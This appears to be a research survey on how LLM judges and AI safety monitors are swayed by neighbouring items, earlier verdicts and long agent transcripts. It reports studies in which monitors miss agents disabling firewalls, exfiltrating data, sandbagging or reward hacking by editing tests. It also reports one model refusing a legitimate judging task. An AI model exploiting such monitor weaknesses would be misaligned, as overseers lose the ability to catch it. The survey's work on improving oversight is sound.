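| Neighbours' texts | Earlier verdicts | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| From A | From A | Reference |
| From A | From B | 7–23% |
| From B | From A | 9–26% |
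| From B | From B | 9–22% |

Both routes therefore matter. As a check, Xie and Alanwar also processed the unedited context the same way, and this reproduced the model's original verdict in 97.8 to 99.5% of cases.

Swapping both parts changed fewer decisions than the two separate swaps added together, for every model and task. In seven of the ten combinations, it changed fewer than either swap alone. The number of changed decisions is a crude guide here, because two changes can push a verdict in opposite directions. The probabilities give a better test. Let $z_{AB}$ be the probability that the target gets a yes decision with texts from A and verdicts from B, and likewise for the other combinations. If the routes made separate contributions that simply added up, then

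$$z_{BB} - z_{AA} = (z_{BA} - z_{AA}) + (z_{AB} - z_{AA}).$$

The failure to add up is the difference between the two sides,

$$J = z_{BB} + z_{AA} - z_{BA} - z_{AB}.$$

At the opposite extreme, the four combinations might behave like four unrelated contexts. If each probability varied independently with variance $v$, swapping only the texts would produce a difference with variance $2v$, and $J$ would have variance $4v$, a ratio of two. Xie and Alanwar found a ratio close to two in nine of the ten model-task pairs, so swapping only the texts or only the verdicts changed the probability almost as much as drawing a whole new context.

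Part of the reason is that the edited contexts don't make sense, since combining texts from A with verdicts from B may give a polite comment the verdict for a threat. In 8.7% of cases, both matched contexts gave clearly higher probabilities than both mismatched ones, or both gave clearly lower probabilities. In nearly all of these, the mismatched contexts gave probabilities closer to one half, so the mismatch seems to have made the model less certain.

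The figures of 7–23% and 9–26% therefore include some disturbance from the mismatch. They show that each route can change decisions, but we can't use them to work out what share of the effect comes through verdicts in an ordinary batch.

Further edits show that the content of the earlier verdicts matters. Lowering each of them by one level, where possible, changed 8 to 54% of target decisions. Replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged each of the same neighbours alone changed only 2 to 12%.

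### Scores already given to the same item

A judge may also see earlier scores for the same item it is assessing. For instance, a system may ask a judge to score a revised answer and include the score from the last round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of such scores. *Anchoring* is a pull towards a number the judge has already seen.

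Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second also stated that the text was a revision. The third added an attempt number and a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark. The prompt presented this score as genuine, but it carried no information about the text, which was the same in all three conditions.

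The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's *d* is the shift divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Model | Change in score | Cohen's *d* | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
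| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

All of the eight models except Llama-3.1-8B gave lower scores. The shift is towards the low prior scores, as anchoring predicts, but its size didn't always depend on the number shown. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt gave the attempt number and prior score. GPT-4.1 assigned almost the same probabilities to the score digits whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summarisation task, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. The model may sometimes respond to the number itself and sometimes only to being told that the text failed before. Since no prior score was above the pass mark, the experiment can't show whether a high one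 would raise the verdict.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns against the rules. For 222 messages that an older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 chose the correct label 21.6% of the time without seeing the older model's label and 11.3% of the time with it. In another set, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 messages correctly on its own, but switched to an assigned wrong label for 17 of them when the prompt included it.

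In an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found a similar dependence within a single answer. They asked GPT-4 to score news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in one output. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. Some of that gap may arise because GPT-4 treats the two qualities as nearly the same thing. Scoring them in separate prompts would show whether it does.

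A second experiment varied the order in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the qualities. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and expert scores was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. This suggests that the earlier scores made the coherence scores somewhat worse. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs.

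These studies point to assimilation, whereas in Chen and colleagues' and Temkit's experiments an earlier verdict on a different item more often produced contrast. This is plausibly because a judge may reasonably treat a previous score for the same text as evidence about that text and move towards it. A score for a different text is not evidence about the new one, but it can set a standard for comparison. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by giving the same judge both kinds of score, and Llama-2-70B's results show that a different item can also produce assimilation.

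### People who judge in sequence

Human judges show both patterns too. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a *range-frequency model* in 1965, according to which people rate an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank. For an item of severity $s$ in a set of $N$ items, the judgement is

$$w\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{r - 1}{N - 1},$$

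where $r$ is the item's rank from the mildest upwards and $w$ is the weight on the range.

If the model gives range and ranking equal weight, a transcript with a severity of 40 gets a judgement of 0.29 among transcripts with severities of 10, 80, 90 and 100, because it is a third of the way up the range and a quarter of the way up the ranking. Among transcripts with severities of 10, 20, 30 and 100, it is still a third of the way up the range but three-quarters of the way up the ranking, so its judgement rises to 0.54. The model thus predicts contrast. The ranking part also resembles a quota, because judging by rank alone would put the same share of every set above a given cut-off.

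*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) describes evidence from court decisions and loan reviews that the current decision tends to go against the previous ones. The evidence comes from a 2016 study of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires by Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue. The proposed explanation is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. An asylum judge who has just granted several cases may feel that the next one is due for a refusal, whatever its merits.

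Contrast can come from the items a person has already seen, as in Parducci's model, or from the person's own earlier decisions, as when they avoid streaks. These correspond roughly to the text and verdict routes. Wang and Pananjady also cite studies of sports judging that found both assimilation and contrast, so neighbours don't push human verdicts in a single direction either.

The resemblance doesn't show that language models have the same biases for the same reasons. An asylum judge decides the first case without knowing the later ones, but a model with 25 items in its prompt reads all of them before it writes any verdict.

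### Testing the direction in a monitor

The direction in which neighbours push a verdict varies across models and tasks, so a developer can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The developer has to test the monitor itself to find the direction, and none of the experiments above used agent transcripts.

A basic test would score each borderline transcript alone, among very bad neighbours and among routine ones, keeping it in the same slot in both batches. The neighbours should have similar lengths in both batches, so that dilution isn't mistaken for contrast. The test should record the signed change in the suspicion score, because a flip rate counts lost and gained flags alike. Comparing both batches with single-item grading would reveal any shift common to both, which Chen and colleagues' design could not.

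To distinguish contrast from a quota, the developer could vary how bad the neighbours are separately from how many of them deserve a flag. To separate the effect of earlier verdicts from that of the transcripts themselves, the developer could present earlier transcripts with verdicts already filled in, as Temkit did, and change only the verdicts. This works even with a commercial model whose output the developer can't edit midway, although verdicts that don't fit their transcripts may also disturb the monitor.

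The test should also vary the number of neighbours, starting from one, and whether they come from the same agent as the borderline transcript. If earlier scores for the same text cause assimilation because they look like evidence, a monitor might also treat an agent's other transcripts as evidence about the borderline one. Very bad transcripts from that agent could then make the borderline one look worse, while equally bad transcripts from unrelated agents could make it look better.

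## Do long agent transcripts interfere with one another in the same way?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether long agent transcripts interfere with one another when judged together. A direct test would have a monitor judge the same transcript alone and then beside several different sets of other transcripts, giving a separate verdict on every transcript each time. The existing experiments instead lengthen one transcript, or join several and ask for a single verdict on the whole. They show that surrounding text can badly disturb a monitor's judgment, but they are only indirect evidence on whether one transcript changes the verdict on another.

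A direct test of interference would need the same transcripts in every condition, because a judge's errors vary with the material even when it reads one transcript at a time. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), these errors can change with a transcript's length, its number of tool calls and the kind of failure it contains. Correcting one web agent's success rate using a judge's error rates on other agents left biases ranging from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points.

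### Systems that read several runs together

Some systems already put several transcripts in one prompt. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool for training agents, has a judge compare a group of runs at the same task and score each from 0 to 1. The judge acts as an overseer because its scores are used as training rewards. OpenPipe recommends four to eight runs per group and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge, but gives no measurements. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a judge that compares the transcripts of two coding agents. Both systems are meant to compare runs, so it isn't necessarily a fault if one run affects how the judge rates another.

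The closest thing to a direct test uses worked solutions to maths problems. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place several solutions in one sequence, label each step as correct or incorrect, and measure the probability a language model assigns to the labels together. They use this joint score as the reward for training a second model to find the first wrong step in a solution. The trained model was up to 15 points more accurate than an untrained one that scored each solution separately.

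Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the gain. However, their trained model reads one solution at a time when in use, and the model they compare it with had no such training. The result shows that joint scores can be a useful training signal, but it doesn't show that verdicts are more accurate when given together.

Gadetsky and colleagues also found a problem resembling assimilation. The joint score could become far too high when every solution had the same label, such as a first error at step two, regardless of where the real errors were. The earlier solutions and their labels act as examples, so the model becomes more likely to predict the same label again. They added a correction for this. The labels were proposed answers, whereas in the verdict channel they are the model's own verdicts.

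### Hidden evidence and changed standards

Suppose an agent copies a password file halfway through a long job. The monitor might miss the copying because of all the other text, which is dilution, or detect it but rate it as minor because the next transcript contains something worse, which is contamination.

In a batch, dilution by neighbouring items also breaks separability, because the verdict on one item then depends on the others in the prompt. The distinction still matters because the two problems need different remedies. A reminder to look for dangerous actions might help a monitor that missed the copying, but not one that found it and misjudged it.

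*Recall*, the share of harmful transcripts that a monitor catches, can't distinguish between the two. A harmless twin, which is the same transcript with the harmful action removed or corrected, can help. For example, a monitor might score transcripts from 1 to 5 and flag those that score at least 4.

| Situation | Harmful transcript | Harmless twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judged alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
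| Other text hides the harmful action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Worse neighbours make everything look milder | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The harmful transcript is no longer flagged in either of the last two rows. When its action is hidden, its score falls to that of its twin. When the monitor's standard changes, both scores fall but the gap between them remains. Real cases may involve both effects, since bad neighbouring transcripts can hide an action and also change the standard.

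Comparing faulty runs with their correct twins also shows whether a judge is detecting the faults or just flagging many runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. Similarly, a monitor that becomes more likely to flag any long transcript will catch more harmful ones without being any better at telling them from harmless ones.

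Other controls vary the surrounding text:

| Control | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Replace the neighbours with neutral text of equal length | Whether the neighbours' content matters, or only their length |
| Fill the prompt with copies of the harmful passage | How much detection falls with length when nothing hides the evidence |
| Point the monitor to the harmful passage but keep the neighbours | Whether the verdict still changes once the evidence is in view |

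### Length, share and competition

The second of these controls appears in work on *guardrails*, models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails on passages placed in neutral Wikipedia text, at total lengths of 256 to 32,768 words. For comparison, it also tested them on texts of the same lengths made up of copies of an unsafe passage.

| What fills the prompt | Unsafe prompts caught at 256 words | Unsafe prompts caught at 32,768 words |
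|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in neutral text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85% | 68% |

Length alone lowered detection by about 18 points, but neutral text lowered it by 51. Chen, Wu and Hu conclude that the main problem is the unsafe passage's shrinking share of the prompt. In another test, they gave six guardrails only the unsafe passage, which raised detection from 48% to 70%.

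False alarms rose by only 1.3 points on average. That average includes four guardrails that often gave unreadable answers on long texts, which counted as false alarms when the text was safe. The other 11 all had false alarm rates 3 to 17 points lower at the greatest length, so they had become more likely to call any text safe. Dilution could also explain this, if the harmless phrases that had set off false alarms became less noticeable too.

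The content of the filler also mattered. Six guardrails judged the same passages inside real chat logs and inside computer code. At 256 words, they caught 69% of the unsafe passages in chat logs and 84% in code. At 32,768 words, they caught 27% and 49%. The passages and lengths were the same, so neither length nor the passages' share of the text can explain the difference between chat logs and code. The sample was small, with about 50 unsafe passages per length, but it suggests that even harmless surroundings differ in how much they interfere.

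One possible mechanism is competition for *attention*, the weighting by which a model decides how much each earlier token contributes to its next one. The weights add up to one. If the evidence has an attention score of $s^*$ and every other token $j$ has a score of $s_j$, the evidence receives the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If the evidence scores 10 and everything else scores 0, the evidence gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 3% among 800,000. Adding another token that scores 10 to the shortest prompt cuts the evidence's share from 96% to 49%. So a lot of irrelevant text or a little similar text can draw attention away from the evidence. A real model has many attention heads, each with its own weighting, and some may stay focused on the evidence.

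*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared the effects of added length and competing text in a lookup task. Small models had to recall a code given in a sentence like "The secret code of the river is 4821." With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around that sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. When similar sentences filled the same space, its accuracy was only 11 to 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the harm came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. Sentences about other words did little harm in the shorter prompts where Liu could measure their effect separately.

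If monitors behave similarly, transcripts from the same project would interfere with one another more than transcripts from unrelated jobs, because they mention the same files and accounts with different details. This is a large extrapolation from models of at most 3 billion parameters looking up a number. Neutral text also impaired the guardrails far more than Liu's models, plausibly because a lookup question specifies what to find, while a guardrail has to detect harm whose form isn't specified in advance.

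### Dangerous actions in very long transcripts

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) measured how well frontier models notice dangerous actions by coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model so that it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

One of their two tests resembles batching. They took a transcript in which an agent disables a firewall against the user's interests and joined it to clean transcripts from other coding sessions. They presented everything as one dialogue and asked for a single true-or-false answer. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as when they read the original transcript alone. At those rates, a monitor that normally missed 2 cases in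 100 would miss between 4 and 60.

Placing text on both sides of a transcript could reduce detection more than placing it on one side. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a model that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of cases. Detection fell far less for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. More reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the firewall test with text in front, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger reasoning allowance it was given.

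In the other test, they added an obviously dangerous command to a clean transcript, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address. All three models missed more of these commands in long transcripts, especially near the middle. The models could identify the commands when the transcript ended right after them, even with all the earlier text still in the prompt, which points to dilution.

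The effect of reminders fits this explanation. When Martin and Roger inserted a note after each tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions, it caught more of the obvious commands. The notes didn't help with the firewall case when it had 300,000 tokens on each side. The models may have overlooked the action, or they may have seen it and considered it routine after reading so much routine work. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it didn't include a comparison with neutral text of equal length and didn't require the models to cite evidence for answering "false".

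Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with obvious commands inserted. This made it much better at finding similar commands, but its improvement on the firewall test was not statistically significant.

### When harmless transcripts look suspicious

Long transcripts can also lead a monitor to suspect harmless behaviour. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, used a simulated banking task in which an agent reads a user's emails and repays the money she owes her friends. They created four kinds of violation:

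- paying an email address that differs from the right one by a single letter
- paying the wrong person for a stated role
- splitting a forbidden payment into smaller ones
- spending from a budget that the user had ruled out

They lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens with extra email and file searches, and made a harmless twin for each harmful one. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored both versions from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The main measure was the *suspicion gap*, the average score of the harmful transcripts minus that of their twins.

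According to the abstract, standard monitors scored benign transcripts higher than malicious ones when the transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. The results section describes a milder failure: the gap between benign and malicious scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to almost zero in the longest transcripts. Either way, the scores were not useful for distinguishing malicious transcripts from benign ones.

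Yang and colleagues argue that an overloaded monitor loses track of the facts and falls back on general suspicion. If so, dilution is only part of the explanation, because it works by hiding a violation, and a harmless twin has none. Adding routine searches should not make that twin look worse. The added text would then be changing how the monitor judges ordinary actions, as in contamination, although here the text comes from the same run. A near-zero gap between harmful and harmless scores can't establish this, since it would also appear if the harmful scores fell to the level of the harmless ones.

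The length groups also differ in ways other than length. In the longest group, inserted searches made up 53 to 58% of the text for three of the violations but only 6% for split payments. The result for split payments is therefore weak evidence about the effect of added text.

Yang and colleagues address this by having one model read the whole transcript and write a *ledger*, a neutral list of relevant facts, without judging anything. A second model reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, this method restored Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

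Asking for a neutrally worded list of facts also avoided refusals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge transcripts with split payments directly, it refused in 80 to 100% of cases, apparently because it mistook the prompt for a request to help with money laundering. But a neutral list sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model gave them low scores.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the ledger. Its first stage had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what sort of fact to look for, while the standard monitor had only a general instruction to find suspicious behaviour. Part of the ledger's gain may come from these more specific prompts rather than from separating the facts from the verdict.

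*Back to Basics* (2026) supports the two-stage design on a wider set of monitors. One model selects actions from a transcript, and another judges them using the exact tool calls and outputs and hints from automatic analysis tools. Keeping the original calls reduces the risk that a summary makes a dangerous action look ordinary. With the hints, this design had the highest AUROC for all six weak monitors in the study. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also caught the most attacks for five of them.

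### Reading a transcript in pieces

Another way to reduce the surrounding text is *chunked monitoring*, in which the monitor reads a transcript in pieces, scores each one, and keeps the highest score. A small experiment compared this with reading the whole transcript at once. It used GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor and transcripts from MALT, a collection published by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The transcripts included 293 harmless runs and 260 runs with *sandbagging*, in which the agent deliberately did less than it could in some way. None exceeded 150,000 tokens, and each piece contained 20 messages.

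| What the agent did | Missed cases recovered by reading in pieces |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the task | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused the task | about 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | few |
| Reasoned about the task in unneeded ways | none of 53 |
| Gave up early | none of 17 |

The model accepts up to a million tokens, and in OpenAI's own tests it found every planted fact at that length. Those tests evidently don't predict how well it recognises misbehaviour in far shorter transcripts.

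Where reading the transcript in pieces helped, the evidence may have been concentrated in a few messages that other text could easily drown out. But splitting the transcript also removes earlier text that might have changed the monitor's standard, so the gain doesn't prove that dilution was the problem. Splitting helped with both shorter and longer transcripts. In the last two categories, the monitor scored almost every run near zero under both methods, so it probably didn't recognise the behaviour at all.

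Taking the highest of many scores also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags each piece with probability $\alpha$, and these errors are independent, it flags a harmless transcript of $k$ pieces with probability

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k.$$

With a 1% false alarm rate per piece, a transcript of 40 pieces gets at least one false alarm 33% of the time. The MALT experiment had no false alarms, but other monitors may do much worse. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitors did worse when they had to give a verdict after every step of a chain of reasoning than when they saw the finished chain. In the stepwise test, Claude Fable 5 cleared 97% of the sound chains, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 18%. These monitors reread a growing text instead of judging separate pieces, but each verdict is still another chance for a false alarm.

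### From one long transcript to a batch of them

A batch of 25 transcripts with 30,000 tokens each has 750,000 tokens, close to the length at which Martin and Roger's monitors missed far more. Some dilution is therefore likely in large batches of long transcripts, even if the neighbours are harmless and unrelated. The verdict on a transcript would depend on its neighbours' length as well as their content. Shuffling the batch would change each transcript's position but not the amount of text around it.

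Dilution could be weaker in a batch than in these experiments. When a monitor has to write a verdict for transcript 14, the label directs it to that transcript, somewhat as a reminder would. In Martin and Roger's firewall test, nothing marked where one session ended and another began, so the clean sessions could also have looked like background to the dangerous one.

Contamination between transcripts remains largely untested. The added text in these experiments was harmless, so they can't show whether a mildly suspicious transcript looks better or worse next to a very bad one. No monitor judged one transcript after writing a verdict on another, so the experiments also couldn't test the effect of earlier verdicts, which changed many decisions about short texts.

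Results for one monitor may not hold for another. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), seven monitors compared pairs of agent runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short runs did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short runs did not predict the drop. So a monitor whose verdicts on short items hardly depend on the other items judged with them would still need a separate test on long transcripts.

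## When does an overseer need to see several items together?

Giving an overseer one transcript per prompt prevents contamination between transcripts, but also removes information the overseer may need. Comparing items can help a judge tell good work from bad, and some kinds of misconduct can't be seen in any single transcript.

### Comparison as an aid to grading

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *BatchEval*, argued that human graders do better than language models partly because they compare texts with one another as well as with the criteria. They therefore had GPT-4 grade texts in batches of ten. The model analysed all ten texts before giving each a decimal score. After each round, they used the scores so far to form new batches, each with a mix of good and bad texts. They averaged each text's scores over five rounds.

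The table shows the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings of chatbot replies.

| How GPT-4 saw the replies | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.682 |
| One at a time, with fixed graded examples | 0.700 |
| In batches of similar quality | 0.671 |
| In random batches | 0.731 |
| In batches of mixed quality | 0.752 |

Across four kinds of text, the mixed batches raised the correlation by an average of 0.065 compared with the best earlier methods. They also cost 36% less, mainly because the single-item methods averaged 20 scores for each text.

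Whether comparison helped depended on which replies were graded together. Batches of similar quality did slightly worse than grading one reply at a time. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues measured how far a batch's average score was from the average that the same texts received over all rounds. This gap was smaller when the texts in a batch varied more in quality. Neighbours could therefore distort scores as well as improve them, and the method worked best when the distortion was small.

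Averaging over different batches helps for a reason that a standard identity makes clear. If a text's true score is $y$ and its scores over $N$ rounds are $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ with average $\bar{s}$, then

$$(\bar{s} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2.$$

Variation between batches is a fault when each text gets only one score, but it can cancel out when several scores are averaged. The squared error of the average score equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance. Suppose the true score is 3. A judge that gives 2.5 twice has an average squared error of 0.25, and averaging doesn't reduce it. A judge that gives 2 and 4 has an average squared error of 1, but its average score is exactly right.

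Grading in batches beats single-item grading only if the batches add information or offset errors that the judge makes every time it sees the text alone. Variation alone isn't enough, because random noise raises the average error by as much as it raises the variance, so the final error is no smaller.

### One score or fifteen

In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro grade search results for relevance from 0 to 3, either once or 15 times, and compared the two approaches. The table shows GPT-4o's scores when it graded 90 passages for each legal query. The measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages rank in the top ten.

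| How GPT-4o saw the passages | One score each | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.9 | 46.8 |
| Batches of 30, same prompts repeated | 43.6 | 47.1 |
| Batches of 30, same neighbours in new orders | 40.4 | 50.6 |
| Batches of 30, new neighbours and orders | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| All 90 together, in new orders | 29.0 | 45.1 |

Batching made the ranking slightly worse when each passage was scored once, but clearly better when each passage got 15 scores from changing batches of 30. The repeated batches needed only a thirtieth as many calls as grading one passage at a time. Most of the improvement came from changing the order of the passages, and changing which passages were batched together added a little more. The models could hardly distinguish relevant from irrelevant passages near the end of the batch when all 90 were in one prompt.

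The best batched method beat repeated single-item grading in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection with 90 passages. The exception was Claude Sonnet 3 on the legal queries, where grading one passage at a time scored 43.5 and batched grading scored 41.3.

Korikov and colleagues suggest that larger prompts produce more varied scores, so averaging has more errors to cancel. Averaging may also help by breaking ties, since many passages get the same grade on a four-level scale and averaging 15 varied grades separates them. If that is the main reason, the neighbouring passages help by making the scores vary, and the model may learn little from their content.

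Neither study is good evidence for reading each batch once. Yuan and colleagues found that individual batched scores were more accurate than individual single-item scores, but Korikov and colleagues' results with one score per passage suggest the opposite.

### Choosing between close answers

The case for comparison is stronger when an overseer has to choose the better of two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different scores, so many answers tied. Landesberg then showed it 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better.

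| Measure | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that ended in a tie | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of the possible improvement over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 evidently had much of the information that was lost when it scored answers separately. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it almost always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were right.

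The overall gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs compared an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. It also comes from choices between two answers, and Landesberg did not find the same advantage in every test with four. Comparison can also introduce errors. *The Oversight Gap* cites a 2025 study by Tripathi and colleagues in which irrelevant features of an answer reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

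### Groups of agent transcripts

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether comparing agent transcripts helps a judge detect *reward hacks*. In a reward hack, an agent gets a high score without doing the job properly, for example by editing the tests that its code has to pass. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 517 transcripts, 249 of them harmless, and software engineers checked them. Six models then read the transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

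GPT-5.2's detection score rose from 45% when it read transcripts one at a time to 63% when it read them in groups. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for harmless transcripts. The F1 score for hacks combines the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are correct. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 points in groups of ten.

Part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for flagging. When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, all of its flags were correct, but it missed most of the hacks. A judge that cautious would raise its F1 by flagging more transcripts, even if it got no better at ranking hacks above harmless work. Comparing AUROC would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

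The mix of transcripts also mattered. All the models were better at identifying the type of hack when 90% of a group was harmless than when 25% was. Deshpande and colleagues think a larger number of harmless transcripts helps a judge see what is unusual about a hack. The result also means a monitor's performance on a given hack could depend on how many other agents were hacking at the time.

The reported averages don't show how often a particular verdict changed with the items judged alongside it. In a separate check, repeated runs of the same model agreed on about 90% of verdicts. These runs varied both the grouping and the random sampling, so the grouping alone may not explain the disagreement on the remaining roughly 10%.

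### What a single transcript can't reveal

In all these experiments, a good enough judge could in principle have reached the right verdict from one item, but some questions require seeing several. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) gives an everyday example from 220 runs of a document-processing system. A monitor that examined single runs found that one stage treated every document as an invoice. Monitors that compared runs found a different fault: later stages never processed some of the expected documents.

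In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu works out the best possible performance of a monitor that sees only one transcript. In Xu's main example, a user asks an AI service with many customers for a personal detail, such as their delivery address. A bug may cause the service to reply with another customer's address. The monitor sees only the request and the reply, and has to approve or block the reply.

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of transcripts when the service works properly and $P_1$ the distribution when it leaks. The *total variation distance*, $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

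*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the clean transcripts that the monitor approves and the violating ones that it blocks. If $A$ is the set of transcripts the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

The last step holds because TV is, by definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set. The limit applies however intelligent the monitor is, because it depends only on what the monitor sees.

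If the leaked address always looks like a plausible address for the user, clean and leaking transcripts have the same distribution. The total variation distance between them is then 0, and a monitor that sees one transcript at a time can't do better than 50%. It could catch every leak by blocking everything, but that would also block every correct reply.

Now suppose that half of the leaks show the wrong kind of information, such as a blood group in place of an address, and the other half look normal. TV is 0.5, so the limit is 75%. A monitor reaches it by blocking every reply with the wrong kind of information and approving the rest, which catches half of the leaks and approves all the clean transcripts. If it also blocked a tenth of the normal-looking replies, it would catch another 5% of the leaks but wrongly block 10% of the clean transcripts.

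Real monitors can fall far below the limit. When every leak showed the wrong kind of information, a 20-line program found them all, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. Xu then told seven of the models to check whether the reply was of the right kind, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. A monitor that misses violations may therefore need a better instruction, and adding more transcripts to its prompt wouldn't necessarily help.

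### Running the request again

An overseer can test whether a reply depended on another customer's data by changing that data and repeating the user's request. If the reply changes too, it depended on data it should not have used.

Xu tested the benefit of this second run separately from the benefit of a rule that told the monitor to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs. In these tests, TV was 0 for a single transcript. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

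| What the monitor saw | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true record | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Asking a model to imagine the second run didn't help. The model usually repeated the value it had already seen, so the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. Guessing among the four possible values would be expected to match 25% of the time.

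The last row matters for the design of overseers because, when a trusted record exists, looking up the relevant fact can work better than adding another transcript. A lookup also brings in less unrelated text that could affect the verdict.

More runs help when chance can hide a leak. If each run draws the other customer's value at random from four possibilities, a leak goes unnoticed only when all $k$ runs draw the same value, which has probability $4^{1-k}$. With two runs, the best possible balanced accuracy is 87.5%, and Xu measured 88.4%. With four runs, the best possible is 99.2%, and Xu measured 99.3%.

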